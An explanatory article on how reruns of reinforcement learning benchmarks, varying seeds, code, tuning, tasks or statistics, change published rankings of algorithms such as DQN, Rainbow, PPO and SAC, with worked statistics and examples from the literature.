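# How often benchmark reruns overturn earlier rankings of reinforcement learning algorithms

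## How algorithms are ranked, and what counts as overturning a ranking

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. Researchers have used it to train programs that play video and board games and steer robots. Researchers who introduce a new algorithm usually argue for it by running it against older ones on a benchmark, a shared set of test tasks, and reporting that it scores higher. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, surveyed the reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, one of the main machine learning conferences, and found that 91% of those with experiments included performance evaluation.

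Other researchers later rerun some of these comparisons, and the algorithms do not always finish in the same order. How often a ranking fails depends on what counts as a "rerun" and a "failure". A rerun can be anything from starting the same program again to running a new experiment on other tasks. A failure can be anything from slightly lower scores to a win for the algorithm that originally lost.

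### Agents, runs and seeds

The learning program is the agent, and the game or simulator it acts in is the environment. In the loop that Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) describe in *Rainbow*, the environment provides an observation, the agent responds with an action, and the environment provides a reward, which is a single number. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been best. In a video game, the observation is the screen, the action is a joystick move, and the reward is the points just scored. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions. The return is the total reward the agent collects in one episode, such as one full game. Many algorithms train on a discounted return, in which later rewards count for less, but benchmark tables mostly report the plain sum.

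In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy, or an estimate of the return that each action will lead to, and training adjusts the network's weights. A run is one complete training of one algorithm on one task. Two runs of the same algorithm can end very differently. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat and each trained agent to one animal. Some rats learn a maze faster than others, so a single rat is not enough to judge the subspecies. Agents differ because they start with different random weights and then go through different experiences. An agent also generates its own training data, so early luck changes the data it learns from later. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares learning curves and finds that they vary less in standard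 supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, than in deep reinforcement learning.

The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run. In *GzDRL* (2026), which presents a tool for training agents in the Gazebo robot simulator, five runs on a hovering task with the same seed produced learning curves that lay on top of each other, while the curves from five runs that differed only in their seeds spread well apart. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) that fixing the seed does not always make a run repeatable, because graphics processors and machine learning software can add randomness.

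Hyperparameters are settings that a researcher chooses before training, such as the size of the network or the learning rate (how large a correction each update makes). Patterson and colleagues call an algorithm with all of these set a "fully-specified algorithm". A benchmark can only score fully specified algorithms, but papers usually make claims about the algorithm in general. Much of the argument over reruns comes from that mismatch.

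### The algorithms and the test suites

Six algorithms recur throughout the literature on reruns:

- DQN (deep Q-network) estimates from raw screen pixels the return that each possible action will lead to, and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate.
- Rainbow is DQN with six separately published improvements built into one agent.
- TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) adjusts the policy directly and limits how far a single update can move it.
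- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) keeps updates small by a simpler and cheaper calculation.
- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) handles continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, by training one network to act and another to estimate how good the action is.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) has the same two-part design and adds a bonus for randomness in the policy, which keeps the agent exploring.

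The best-known test suite, the Arcade Learning Environment, consists of several dozen Atari 2600 games. Hessel and colleagues used 57 of them and trained for 200 million frames per game. Atari 100k, a variant that takes less computation, has 26 games and allows only 100,000 steps in each, or two to three hours of play. MuJoCo is a physics simulator, and in its standard tasks an algorithm has to learn to make a simulated body such as Hopper, HalfCheetah or Walker2d move forward. In the StarCraft multi-agent tasks, each agent controls one unit in a battle, and the agents win or lose as a team.

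*D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) introduced a suite for offline reinforcement learning, where the algorithm learns a policy only from recorded data. The recordings come from the MuJoCo bodies, mazes, a simulated robot hand and a simulated kitchen, among others, and researchers use the simulator only to test the finished policy. Minari is a newer collection that rebuilds the D4RL datasets in a common format and, unlike D4RL, still has active maintainers. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) used 114 datasets taken from Minari or generated with its code. The rebuilt datasets are not identical to the originals, so Minari and D4RL scores are not strictly comparable, even when the task has the same name.

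### From runs to a ranking

To rank algorithms, researchers first reduce each run to a single number, and they do this in several ways. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* averages the returns of all episodes during training, which gives higher scores to agents that learn quickly. Omi and colleagues test the final policy over 100 episodes. Hessel and colleagues test the best snapshot of each agent, which inflates the scores of agents whose performance swings up and down during training.

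Raw returns also live on different scales. A good HalfCheetah policy collects a return in the thousands, while an episode in D4RL's AntMaze, a maze for a four-legged robot, pays 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. To put tasks side by side, Fu and colleagues rescale each return between two reference points:

normalised score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

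D4RL normalises scores so that a policy that acts at random gets 0 and an expert gets 100. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the reference returns for HalfCheetah as −280.18 and 12,135.0, so a policy with a return of 6,000 scores 100 × 6,280.18 / 12,415.18, or 50.6. On Atari the usual upper reference is a human player, so the scores are called "human-normalised".

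This rescaling cannot change the ranking on a single task, because it subtracts the same number from every algorithm's return and divides by the same number. It can change the ranking across tasks, because the reference points determine how much weight each task gets. D4RL uses one expert value for all HalfCheetah datasets, while Omi and colleagues use the average return of the recordings in each dataset. If a dataset of mediocre play has an average return of 4,000, an extra 1,000 points of return adds 23 points to the normalised score under their rule and 8 under D4RL's, so doing well on that dataset counts almost three times as much.

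An algorithm run N times on each of M tasks has N × M normalised scores, which a paper combines into one. The general form is a weighted sum of the task averages, with weights that add up to 1. Equal weights are the common choice, and Jordan and colleagues warn that an algorithm may come first only because the weights suit it. One remedy they examine takes the weights from the solution of a two-player game, so that no algorithm can win through the choice of weights alone. Many Atari papers instead use the median over tasks, which can rank algorithms differently from the mean. If one algorithm scores 20, 50 and 500 on three games and a rival scores 60, 70 and 80, the mean puts the first ahead (190 to 70), but the median puts the rival ahead (70 to 50). In real data, Agarwal and colleagues found that the order of well-known Atari algorithms depends on whether one takes the median or the interquartile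 mean, the average of the middle half of the scores.

Algorithms are ranked by their final score, which is typically based on only three to ten runs per task.

### Five kinds of rerun

Computer scientists use conflicting terms for repeated experiments. According to *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026), the Association for Computing Machinery uses "reproducibility" when a different team uses the same setup and "replicability" when a different team uses a different setup. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, base their definitions on data and code instead. They call a result reproducible if it holds with the same data and code, replicable if it holds with different data but the same code, robust if it holds with the same data but different code, and generalisable if it holds when both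 differ.

Neither scheme has a separate category for reruns that give an old baseline good settings for the first time. But the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a poorly chosen baseline, along with random seeds and hidden implementation details, among the reasons two algorithms may only appear to differ. Sorting reruns by what they change is more useful for studying rankings.

| Kind of rerun | What changes | What a new order would point to |
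|---|---|---|
| Same code and settings | At most the seeds | Chance |
| New code for the same algorithm | The program | Details that the name of the algorithm does not fix |
| Retuned baselines | Hyperparameters of the older algorithms | Unequal tuning effort |
| Other tasks or training lengths | The test | An advantage that holds only in some conditions |
| New statistics on old runs | The calculation | A misreading of the original scores |

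Running the same code with the original seeds checks little beyond whether the program still works. Agarwal and colleagues object to fixing seeds as a cure for irreproducible results because it doesn't show whether the algorithm would do well with other seeds, and the chosen seeds may favour one algorithm over another. Rerunning the code with new seeds tests whether the original result was due to luck.

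Reimplementing an algorithm can change its score substantially. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) lists two programs called Rainbow. After 200 million training steps or frames, the one from Hessel and colleagues has a median human-normalised score of 231, and the one in Google's Dopamine library has 145.8. The Dopamine version leaves out three of Rainbow's six improvements, so the two programs do not implement strictly the same algorithm.

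The clearest example of retuning also involves Rainbow. SimPLe is an algorithm for Atari 100k that learns a model of the game and practises inside it. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) gives SimPLe a median of 10.17% of human performance, against 2.27% for Rainbow with earlier settings and 20.42% for Rainbow with settings suited to short training. The last result overturned the broad claim that SimPLe learns from less data than Rainbow can, which is the claim readers mostly care about. If algorithms are ranked with their settings fixed, the earlier ranking stands, because SimPLe still beats Rainbow with the old settings.

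Training length can change a ranking because learning curves can cross or separate late. Hessel and colleagues tested Rainbow by removing one component at a time. When they removed the component that learns a whole distribution of returns rather than an average, the agent kept pace with full Rainbow for the first 40 million frames and then fell behind, so a study that stopped at that point would have reported no difference.

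Applying new statistics to old runs requires no further training, only the individual scores from those runs. Agarwal and colleagues got such scores from the researchers who wrote several earlier papers and recomputed the comparisons with the uncertainty included.

Most reruns change more than one thing, so it is hard to tell what caused a change in ranking. Omi and colleagues report that across 49 shared datasets, the offline algorithm IQL overtakes the older BCQ after tuning, and they attribute the change to hyperparameters. But their reference scores come from the original authors' code and their tuned scores mostly from a different library, d3rlpy, so the comparison mixes the effects of tuning and new code. They did check one algorithm, CQL, for this problem and found that the original code performed about as well as their tuned version. That makes tuning the likelier explanation for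 IQL and BCQ too, but it doesn't rule out the change of code.

### Four outcomes

Suppose a paper reports 70 for its new algorithm A and 60 for the baseline B, and a rerun scores both again. The numbers in this table are invented. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two scores, calculated by a method whose intervals would contain the true difference in 95% of repeated experiments.

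| Outcome | A | B | Difference A − B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order confirmed | 71 | 60 | 11 | 5 to 17 |
| Lower scores, same order | 48 | 39 | 9 | 3 to 15 |
| Vanished gap | 64 | 62 | 2 | −5 to 9 |
| Reversal | 58 | 67 | −9 | −15 to −3 |

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes results reproducibility, where a new implementation gives statistically similar values, from inferential reproducibility, where different setups lead to similar conclusions. If a rerun gives lower scores but ranks the algorithms in the same order, it reproduces the conclusions but not the values. The opposite can happen when someone recalculates the statistics on old runs and a reported gap between algorithms disappears, which changes the conclusion even though every score is the same.

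Lower scores in the same order do not overturn a ranking, but they can shrink the lead of one algorithm over another. DQN has a published median score of 79.3 in the table that compares the two versions of Rainbow. Rainbow leads DQN by about 152 points in the original program and by about 67 in the Dopamine version, so more than half of the lead depends on the choice of program and test rules.

A vanished gap means that there is no longer evidence of a difference, not that the two algorithms are equal. A small rerun has wide intervals and will fail to detect real differences. If B scores two points higher than A but the interval for A's lead runs from −9 to 5, the result is a vanished gap rather than a reversal, even though the order has flipped, because the interval includes zero. Many reruns report scores without intervals, so only the order of the scores can be counted, and any tally of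 reversals based on them will include some flips that are only noise.

### Counting changes of order

With more than two algorithms, a rerun can confirm some parts of a ranking and overturn others. The pairwise reversal rate is the share of all algorithm pairs that the two rankings put in different orders. A ranking of n algorithms contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

If the published ranking of five algorithms is A B C D E and a rerun produces B A C E D, then A and B have swapped, and so have D and E. That is two of the 10 possible pairs, so the reversal rate is 20%.

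Kendall's tau expresses the same comparison on a scale from 1 (same order) to −1 (opposite order). It is the number of pairs in agreement minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Here that is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. If there are no ties, tau = 1 − 2 × reversal rate.

The simple conversion between tau and the reversal rate fails when there are ties. In the formula of Omi and colleagues, a pair counts +1 if both rankings agree on it, −1 if they reverse it, and 0 if either ranking has the two tied. If the rerun had swapped A and B but left D and E tied, there would be eight agreements, one reversal and one tie. Tau would be 0.7, but converting the 10% reversal rate would give 0.8.

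A conflicting winner is an algorithm that ranks first in a study but not in a larger reference study. The winner can change even when tau is high, and stay the same when tau is low. In the example above, tau is 0.6 but the winner changed from A to B. If the rerun had produced A E D C B, six of the ten pairs would have flipped and tau would be −0.2, but A would still have won. Studies also differ in how strictly they apply the term. Omi and colleagues, who compare small random subsets of their datasets with the full continuous-control suite, count a conflict only if the subset has a different winner under both of the summary statistics they use.

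The rates of reversed pairs and changed winners have different chance levels. Shuffling a ranking at random reverses half of the pairs on average, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0. With ten algorithms, the same shuffle changes the winner nine times out of ten.

Hessel and colleagues, for example, tested agents on Atari games under two starting conditions. With "no-op starts", the agent does nothing for up to 30 actions before playing. With "human starts", it takes over at a random point early in a human expert's game. All the agents below Rainbow are DQN or variants of it, and the figures are median human-normalised scores.

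| Agent | No-op starts | Human starts | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 223% | 153% | Own runs |
| Distributional DQN | 164% | 125% | Own runs |
| Dueling DDQN | 151% | 117% | Earlier paper |
| Prioritised DDQN | 140% | 128% | Earlier paper |
| Noisy DQN | 118% | 102% | Own runs |
| DDQN | 117% | 110% | Earlier paper |
| DQN | 79% | 68% | Earlier paper |

Three of the 21 pairs change order between the columns, and Rainbow ranks first in both. Prioritised DDQN moves past both Dueling DDQN and Distributional DQN, and DDQN moves past Noisy DQN. The reversal rate is 14% and tau is about 0.71.

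This example shows two weaknesses of the reversal rate. It counts the swap of Noisy DQN and DDQN in full, although they were only one point apart in the first column. It also depends on which pairs are counted. The paper's claim that Rainbow beats the others concerns six pairs, none of which flipped, so the reversal rate is 0% over those pairs and 14% over all pairs. Both figures are correct, so a reported rate should be accompanied by the set of pairs it covers.

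### Two hard cases

Sometimes the original results never established a ranking to overturn. The paper introducing M-IQN, a later relative of DQN, reported a higher median score on Atari than Dopamine's Rainbow. Agarwal and colleagues put 95% intervals around both medians, using three runs per game for M-IQN and five for Rainbow. The intervals overlapped heavily, so the higher median was not good evidence that M-IQN was better.

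Overlapping confidence intervals don't prove that two algorithms are tied. Suppose one scores 60 and the other 68, each with a margin of error of 5. Their intervals overlap between 63 and 65. But independent errors partly cancel, so the difference of 8 has a margin of about 7, and its interval stays above zero. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend computing an interval for the difference when the separate intervals overlap. If that interval includes zero, the case counts as a vanished gap.

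If somebody trains both algorithms again and Rainbow comes out ahead, the published order is reversed. But a rerun will flip two equally good algorithms about half the time even if nobody made a mistake, so a field that publishes many near-ties will have a high reversal rate for this reason alone. Jordan and colleagues avoid this problem by counting how many algorithms have intervals that overlap with the leader's. In one of their examples, with 50 seeds for each algorithm and task, several algorithms could each have been the best. A rerun that reorders such a group does not contradict any conclusion the original data supported.

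The other hard case is comparing a new run with a score copied from an older paper. Hessel and colleagues copied four of the seven scores in the Rainbow table and marked them as copies. Copying scores saves a lot of computing but is safe only if the test rules match. Omi and colleagues note that papers on offline learning have reused scores across different versions of the same environment, such as v0 and v2, as if the versions were interchangeable.

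*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) shows how much the rules can matter. It scores agents against human world records, so its percentages are very low. Rainbow's median was 4.20% under its original rules and 2.61% under stricter ones, in which, among other changes, the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action. That drop of 1.59 points is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow when both follow the same procedure. If a new algorithm beat Rainbow by 1.8 points under the strict rules, it would seem to lead by only 0.2 points when compared with Rainbow's 4.20% from the original rules.

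Mismatched evaluation rules have also produced a wrong published ranking. CURL and DER are both algorithms for Atari 100k, and the published scores put CURL ahead. CURL's score came from an evaluation that takes the maximum of several test scores, while DER's came from the end of training. Agarwal and colleagues tested DER under CURL's rules and got results far above those reported for CURL, and their 100 runs of each algorithm strongly support DER as the better one. This counts as a reversal because both algorithms faced the same test. A new score that is higher or lower than a copied one does not count until someone has run both algorithms under the same rules.

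## Random seeds and the chance of a wrong order

When a rerun changes only the seeds, the chance that the ranking changes depends on how far apart the algorithms' true average returns are, how much each algorithm's returns vary from run to run, and how many runs go into each average.

### Why identical settings give different returns

Returns can vary enormously from seed to seed. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained one program three times, changing only the seed, on a simulated robot task of picking up an object and putting it in a target place. The returns were 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9, and their average, about 965, is far from all three.

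Scores split like this when a task has a threshold that an agent either crosses or doesn't. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and it loses one point per step until it reaches a flag or 200 steps have passed. An agent that never reaches the flag scores −200 in every episode, so its data contain no sign that any action is better than another. If it reaches the flag early by luck, it learns from that success and soon repeats it. Li and colleagues ran one program on MountainCar with ten seeds. Eight runs solved the task, scoring around −130, and two stayed at exactly −200, for an average of −144.9. An earlier test of the same program with three seeds had two failures and averaged −178.6. If a fifth of all runs fail, at least two of three seeds will fail about one time in ten.

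Runs can also get stuck on a mediocre solution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated swimmer that gets a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing, without learning to swim. On Hopper, the paper's DDPG agents learned to collect a survival bonus by staying upright until time ran out instead of hopping forward.

Returns from different seeds often form a distribution with two humps. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN 250 times with a popular library's default settings on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. About 70% of the runs clustered around a return of 20 and 30% around 250. The mean is near 89, but hardly any run scored that. A reader who sees only the mean would think DQN usually learns a mediocre policy,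 when it usually learns nothing and sometimes does fairly well.

When an algorithm's runs cluster around two scores, better settings may change how many runs land in each cluster without changing the scores themselves. On Puddle World, another small task, DQN's runs clustered around scores of −600 and −200. Smaller learning steps put more runs in the better cluster but did not improve the best runs.

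### The chance of a wrong order

Suppose the true average returns of two algorithms differ by D, the returns of both scatter with standard deviation s (the "spread" from here on), and each algorithm gets n seeds. An average over n independent runs has a standard deviation of s/√n. The variances of the two averages add up, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of s√(2/n). If the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the worse algorithm comes out ahead with probability

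P(wrong order) = Φ(−D / (s√(2/n)))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For a gap of half a spread and three seeds, s√(2/3) is 0.816s, the ratio is −0.61, and Φ(−0.61) is about 27%.

The table shows this chance alongside the chance that a statistical test detects the gap. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) estimated the detection rates in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* by simulating 10,000 experiments for each case. They used Welch's t-test, a standard test of whether two averages differ, with the usual 5% threshold.

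| Seeds per algorithm | Wrong order, D = 0.5s | Gap detected, D = 0.5s | Wrong order, D = s | Gap detected, D = s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 5% | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 21% | 9% | 6% | 27% |
| 10 | 13% | 19% | 1% | 55% |
| 20 | 6% | 34% | 0.1% | 86% |
| 30 | 3% | 48% | under 0.1% | 97% |

With three seeds and a gap of half a spread, the worse algorithm has the better average more than a quarter of the time. The test doesn't help, because it detects a difference only 5% of the time, the rate expected for two identical algorithms. To detect a gap with 80% probability, Colas and colleagues recommend about 100 seeds for half a spread, 20 for one spread, and 5 to 10 for two.

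Getting only the order right takes fewer seeds. For a 5% chance of a wrong order, the formula gives n ≈ 5.4 × (s/D)², so halving the gap D quadruples the number of seeds needed. A gap of half the spread s takes 22 seeds, and a gap of a fifth of the spread takes 135.

Colas and colleagues ran SAC and TD3, a successor to DDPG, 192 times each on HalfCheetah. SAC's mean score was 0.93 standard deviations higher, which they call a relatively strong effect. According to the formula, a study with three seeds would rank TD3 first 13% of the time, and a study with five seeds would do so 7% of the time.

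Many published improvements are smaller than that. Li and colleagues built a system that uses a language model to rewrite reinforcement learning algorithms and keeps the versions that score best. They started it from good open-source versions of SAC on nine tasks, and with three seeds per program, the rewritten version scored higher on all nine. But six of the nine gains were smaller than the combined spread of the two programs' scores (the square root of the sum of their variances). On Walker2d, the gain was 0.04 of that spread. If the true gap were that size, the original program would score higher in 47% of repeats with three new seeds each.

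### Where the bell curve misleads

Two-humped scores alone do not make the formula much less accurate. Suppose every run scores either 250 or 20, and algorithm A scores 250 in half of its runs while B does so in 30%. With three runs each, B gets more 250s than A in 17% of experiments and the same number in 28%. Splitting the ties evenly puts B ahead 31% of the time, close to the formula's 30%. Colas and colleagues also found that two-humped scores barely change the detection rates. With ten seeds and a gap of one spread, the rate was 54%, compared with 55% for normal scores.

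Rare failures can make a wrong order much more likely. Suppose A scores 240 in every run, while B scores 260 in nine runs out of ten and 20 in the tenth. B's true mean is 236, so A is better on average. But three runs of B contain no failure 73% of the time (0.9³), and B then looks better. The formula would put the chance of a wrong order at 46%. Even with ten seeds, B still looks better in 35% of experiments. Patterson and colleagues found a similar distribution, with a long tail of bad runs, for DQN on Lunar Lander, a small spacecraft-landing task. A study with three seeds will most likely miss the tail and report the average of the good runs.

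Whether ranking B above A is an error depends on what the ranking is for. B does beat A in a typical run, and someone who can train ten agents and keep the best may prefer it, but someone who gets one attempt may not.

Skewed scores also make significance tests less reliable. In simulations by Colas and colleagues, Welch's test gave a false positive in about 10% of comparisons when one of the distributions was skewed, twice the nominal 5%, and adding seeds did not fix this. Rank-based tests, which textbooks often recommend for data that don't follow a bell curve, did even worse when one distribution was skewed and the other symmetric, and adding seeds increased their error rate.

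### One algorithm that looked like two

In the best-known demonstration of seed noise, Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings but different random seeds, split the runs into two groups of five, and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test across the whole of training gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. A difference this large should be very rare between groups of runs that share the same algorithm and settings, as these did.

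That p-value somewhat overstates the evidence, because neighbouring points on a learning curve are not independent. Ten runs can also be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so one striking split shows that this can happen but not how often.

Still, the result raised doubts about papers of the time. Of the seven earlier works that Henderson and colleagues list, five used between three and nine runs. The other two averaged only their best runs, which makes any algorithm whose results vary widely look good.

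Their own comparison of DDPG, TRPO, PPO and ACKTR (a relative of TRPO), with five seeds each, left most of the pairwise differences uncertain. The four algorithms form 18 pairs across HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, and the reported t-tests found a significant difference at the 5% level in only seven. On Walker2d, for instance, ACKTR's average return was 44% higher than DDPG's, but the 95% interval for that difference ran from −81% to +112%.

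Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, worked out how often false differences like Henderson's appear. In their opening example, they presented the same DDPG program as two algorithms, "Algo1" and "Algo2", and compared them on HalfCheetah with five seeds each. Welch's test gave p = 0.031, and a 95% interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564 points, so Algo1 would have been judged better by the usual standards.

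They then took 42 runs of one version of DDPG, drew two groups from them at random, tested the groups for a difference, and repeated this many times. Because both groups came from the same version, any difference the tests found was false. With five seeds per group, Welch's test found one slightly more than 5% of the time. The other method, the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed runs, found one about 10% of the time.

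Significance tests on a few seeds can also miss real differences. Colas and colleagues compared two ways of making DDPG explore, adding noise to its actions or to the weights of its network. With five seeds, the average returns were 3,523 and 4,905, and Welch's test did not find the gap significant (p = 0.1). If the gap was real and of that size, the test had a 51% chance of missing it with five seeds and a 19% chance with ten. When they ran ten seeds, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and the gap was significant (p = 0.0037). But the wrong-order formula gives only a 3% chance that five seeds would have ranked the two methods in the wrong order. Publishing only significant differences will therefore reduce reversals but also discard many correct rankings.

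Choosing the number of seeds from a small pilot study is risky because five runs give a poor estimate of the spread of results. In one example, a pilot that understates the spread by 40% leads researchers to use seven seeds when they need 17.

### Ten thousand simulated papers

These calculations concern two algorithms with fixed settings. Real papers rank several algorithms and tune them, often on the same few runs. Patterson and colleagues simulated this process.

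Patterson and colleagues picked six small control tasks and four algorithms. Two were DQN and a close variant called DeepQ, which differs only in how it penalises prediction errors. The other two, QLearning and ESARSA, use a simpler scheme of fixed features instead of a neural network. DQN and DeepQ had 48 hyperparameter settings each, and the simpler algorithms had 72. They trained each algorithm 250 times on every task with every setting, and treated the algorithms' order in those data as the true one.

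Each simulated paper then drew a few runs per setting from this pool, kept each algorithm's best-scoring setting for each task, and ranked the four algorithms by the results. The table gives the share of papers that reported a wrong order, out of 10,000 simulated for each number of runs.

| Runs per setting | CliffWorld | Acrobot | MountainCar | PuddleWorld | LunarLander | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
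| 3 | 54% | 47% | 22% | 18% | 16% | 7% |
| 10 | 19% | 31% | 9% | 16% | 7% | 0% |
| 30 | 14% | 22% | 7% | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Averaged over the six tasks, the error rate is 27% with three runs, 14% with ten and 9% with thirty. The error rate depends as much on the task as on the number of runs. Three runs are nearly enough on Cartpole, but on Acrobot even thirty runs give a wrong order in more than a fifth of papers.

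A paper counts as wrong here if any of its six pairs is out of order, which is a stricter standard than the two-algorithm formula uses. With four algorithms spaced half a spread apart and three seeds each, any one neighbouring pair would be out of order 27% of the time. The full order would therefore be wrong between 27% of the time, if the three neighbouring pairs always failed together, and 81%, if they never did. Random guessing would be wrong 96% of the time, because four algorithms have 24 possible orders, so even the 54% on CliffWorld is far better than guessing.

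The simulation is biased because the small studies and the "true" order come from the same 250 runs. If two algorithms are nearly tied, the simulated papers tend to reproduce whatever order those runs happened to give. The table therefore measures how often a small study disagrees with a large one. A new set of 250 runs might order a close pair differently, in which case the near-zero rates in the last row would be too low.

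Tuning adds to the error because choosing the setting with the highest noisy average partly selects for luck. If 48 settings are equally good and each gets three runs, their averages scatter by s/√3, and the highest will be about 1.3 spreads above the truth. That is more than twice the half-spread gap in the earlier examples. The excess falls to 0.7 spreads with ten runs and 0.2 with a hundred. Real settings differ in quality, so the actual excess is smaller, but the highest average still tends to overstate the true performance.

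Picking the setting that scored best in tuning tends to overstate an algorithm's performance, because luck helps decide which setting wins. This bias differs between algorithms, so it can change their order. It grows with the number of settings tried and doubles when returns vary twice as much, so noisy algorithms with many hyperparameters gain the most. The lucky setting may also be a poor one, in which case the algorithm does worse than it should when retrained. Patterson and colleagues found that with ten or fewer runs, this bias was several times larger under conventional tuning than under their own procedure, which picks one setting for all tasks together.

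### Picking the winner and testing it again

Choosing a winner on one set of runs and scoring it on another corrects for this kind of luck. Li and colleagues did this for some of the algorithms their system discovered, which let them measure directly how much luck had inflated the winners' scores. For each task, the system screens about 230 candidate programs in short training runs, trains the five most promising ones in full with three seeds each, and keeps the one that scores highest.

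For PPO and DQN, tested on nine tasks, Li and colleagues retrained the winning programs under the same rules. The new scores were lower than the selection scores on seven tasks, by 0.001 to 0.071 on a scale where 1 is roughly the top score for the task, and higher on the other two. They attribute the drops to selection and report the new scores instead.

With only nine tasks, seven or more drops would occur by chance about 9% of the time even if selection had no effect. But theory predicts drops, since the top scorer among five equally good programs with three runs each should score too high by about 0.7 standard deviations of a single run's score. Most papers that introduce an algorithm don't include a second set of runs, so their readers can't tell how much of a winning margin would remain if the runs were repeated.

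### A hundred runs per game

Small control tasks need little enough compute to run hundreds of times. It was harder to find out whether Atari rankings are equally fragile. Agarwal and colleagues did so for Atari 100k by training five algorithms (DER, OTR, CURL, DrQ and SPR) 100 times on each of the 26 games, where earlier papers had mostly used three or five runs. They then drew small samples from those runs and computed the median score for each sample, as if it were a separate paper.

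The medians varied so much from sample to sample that small studies could easily reach opposite conclusions. For example, DER and OTR are both versions of Rainbow with settings suited to short training. The published medians put OTR ahead, but the 100 runs suggest that DER may be better. The median is also biased when there are few runs, because noise changes which games end up in the middle of the list. SPR's typical median differed between 5 runs and 100 runs by about a third of its lead over DrQ.

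Agarwal and colleagues found that reliable comparisons of medians on Atari 100k need closer to 50 or 100 runs, rather than the 20 or 30 commonly thought to be enough. In one test, they compared SPR with itself after raising one copy's scores by a fixed percentage. They needed about 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement in the median and about 100 to detect a 10% improvement.

Rankings can be wrong even though 26 games should average out a lot of noise, because real algorithms win on some games and lose on others, and a few games with huge scores can dominate the average. If one algorithm were better by half the run-to-run standard deviation on every game, three runs per game would rank the plain averages wrongly only about once in a thousand attempts. The median limits the effect of games with huge scores but uses little of the data. With 26 games, it is the midpoint between the 13th and 14th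 ranked game averages, and the other 24 matter only for which side of the middle they fall on. An algorithm could drop to zero on almost half the games and keep the same median.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend the interquartile mean (IQM). With 26 games and ten runs per game, the IQM is the average of the 130 normalised scores left after removing the lowest 65 and the highest 65 from the full set of 260. A single game with very high scores can't dominate the result, which still depends on half of the runs rather than on two games, as the median does. They found that the IQM needs fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement.

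Although the IQM summarizes typical performance well, it is a poor measure of reliability. In the earlier example of an algorithm that scores 260 in nine runs out of ten and 20 in the tenth, the IQM excludes every failed run and is therefore 260.

To show the uncertainty in the IQM, Agarwal and colleagues use a stratified bootstrap, which works as follows:

1. For each game separately, draw as many runs as there are, with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
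2. Compute the IQM of the resulting scores.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

"Stratified" means that runs are resampled separately within each game, so every game keeps its weight. Researchers still use the method, often with very few runs. For example, *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) uses 50,000 resamples of three runs per Atari game.

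Colas and colleagues warned in 2019 against using the bootstrap for samples of fewer than 50 runs, but they were comparing algorithms on a single task. Three runs of one game can produce only ten different resamples, too few for the bootstrap to work well, while three runs of each of 26 games can produce 10²⁶ combinations.

More games don't fully solve the problem, though, because resampling three runs per game still understates their variance by a third on average. For a plain average over many games, that makes the interval about 18% too narrow, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 89% of the time. With ten runs per game, the figure is about 94%. Taking 50,000 resamples can't make up for having too few runs, because it only makes the calculation of the interval more precise.

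Using these tools, Agarwal and colleagues found that DER beat CURL and OTR and that the intervals for M-IQN and Rainbow overlapped. They also examined C51, the distributional version of DQN. Researchers generally considered C51 much better than DQN, but its interval overlapped heavily with that of a DQN trained with Adam, a newer rule for updating the network. Part of the change in how C51 compares with DQN therefore comes from the stronger baseline rather than the statistics.

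| Comparison | Published order | After the reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| CURL and DER, Atari 100k | CURL ahead | DER ahead |
| OTR and DER, Atari 100k | OTR ahead | DER probably ahead |
| M-IQN and Rainbow, full Atari | M-IQN ahead | No clear order |
| C51 and DQN, full Atari | C51 well ahead | No clear order against DQN with Adam |

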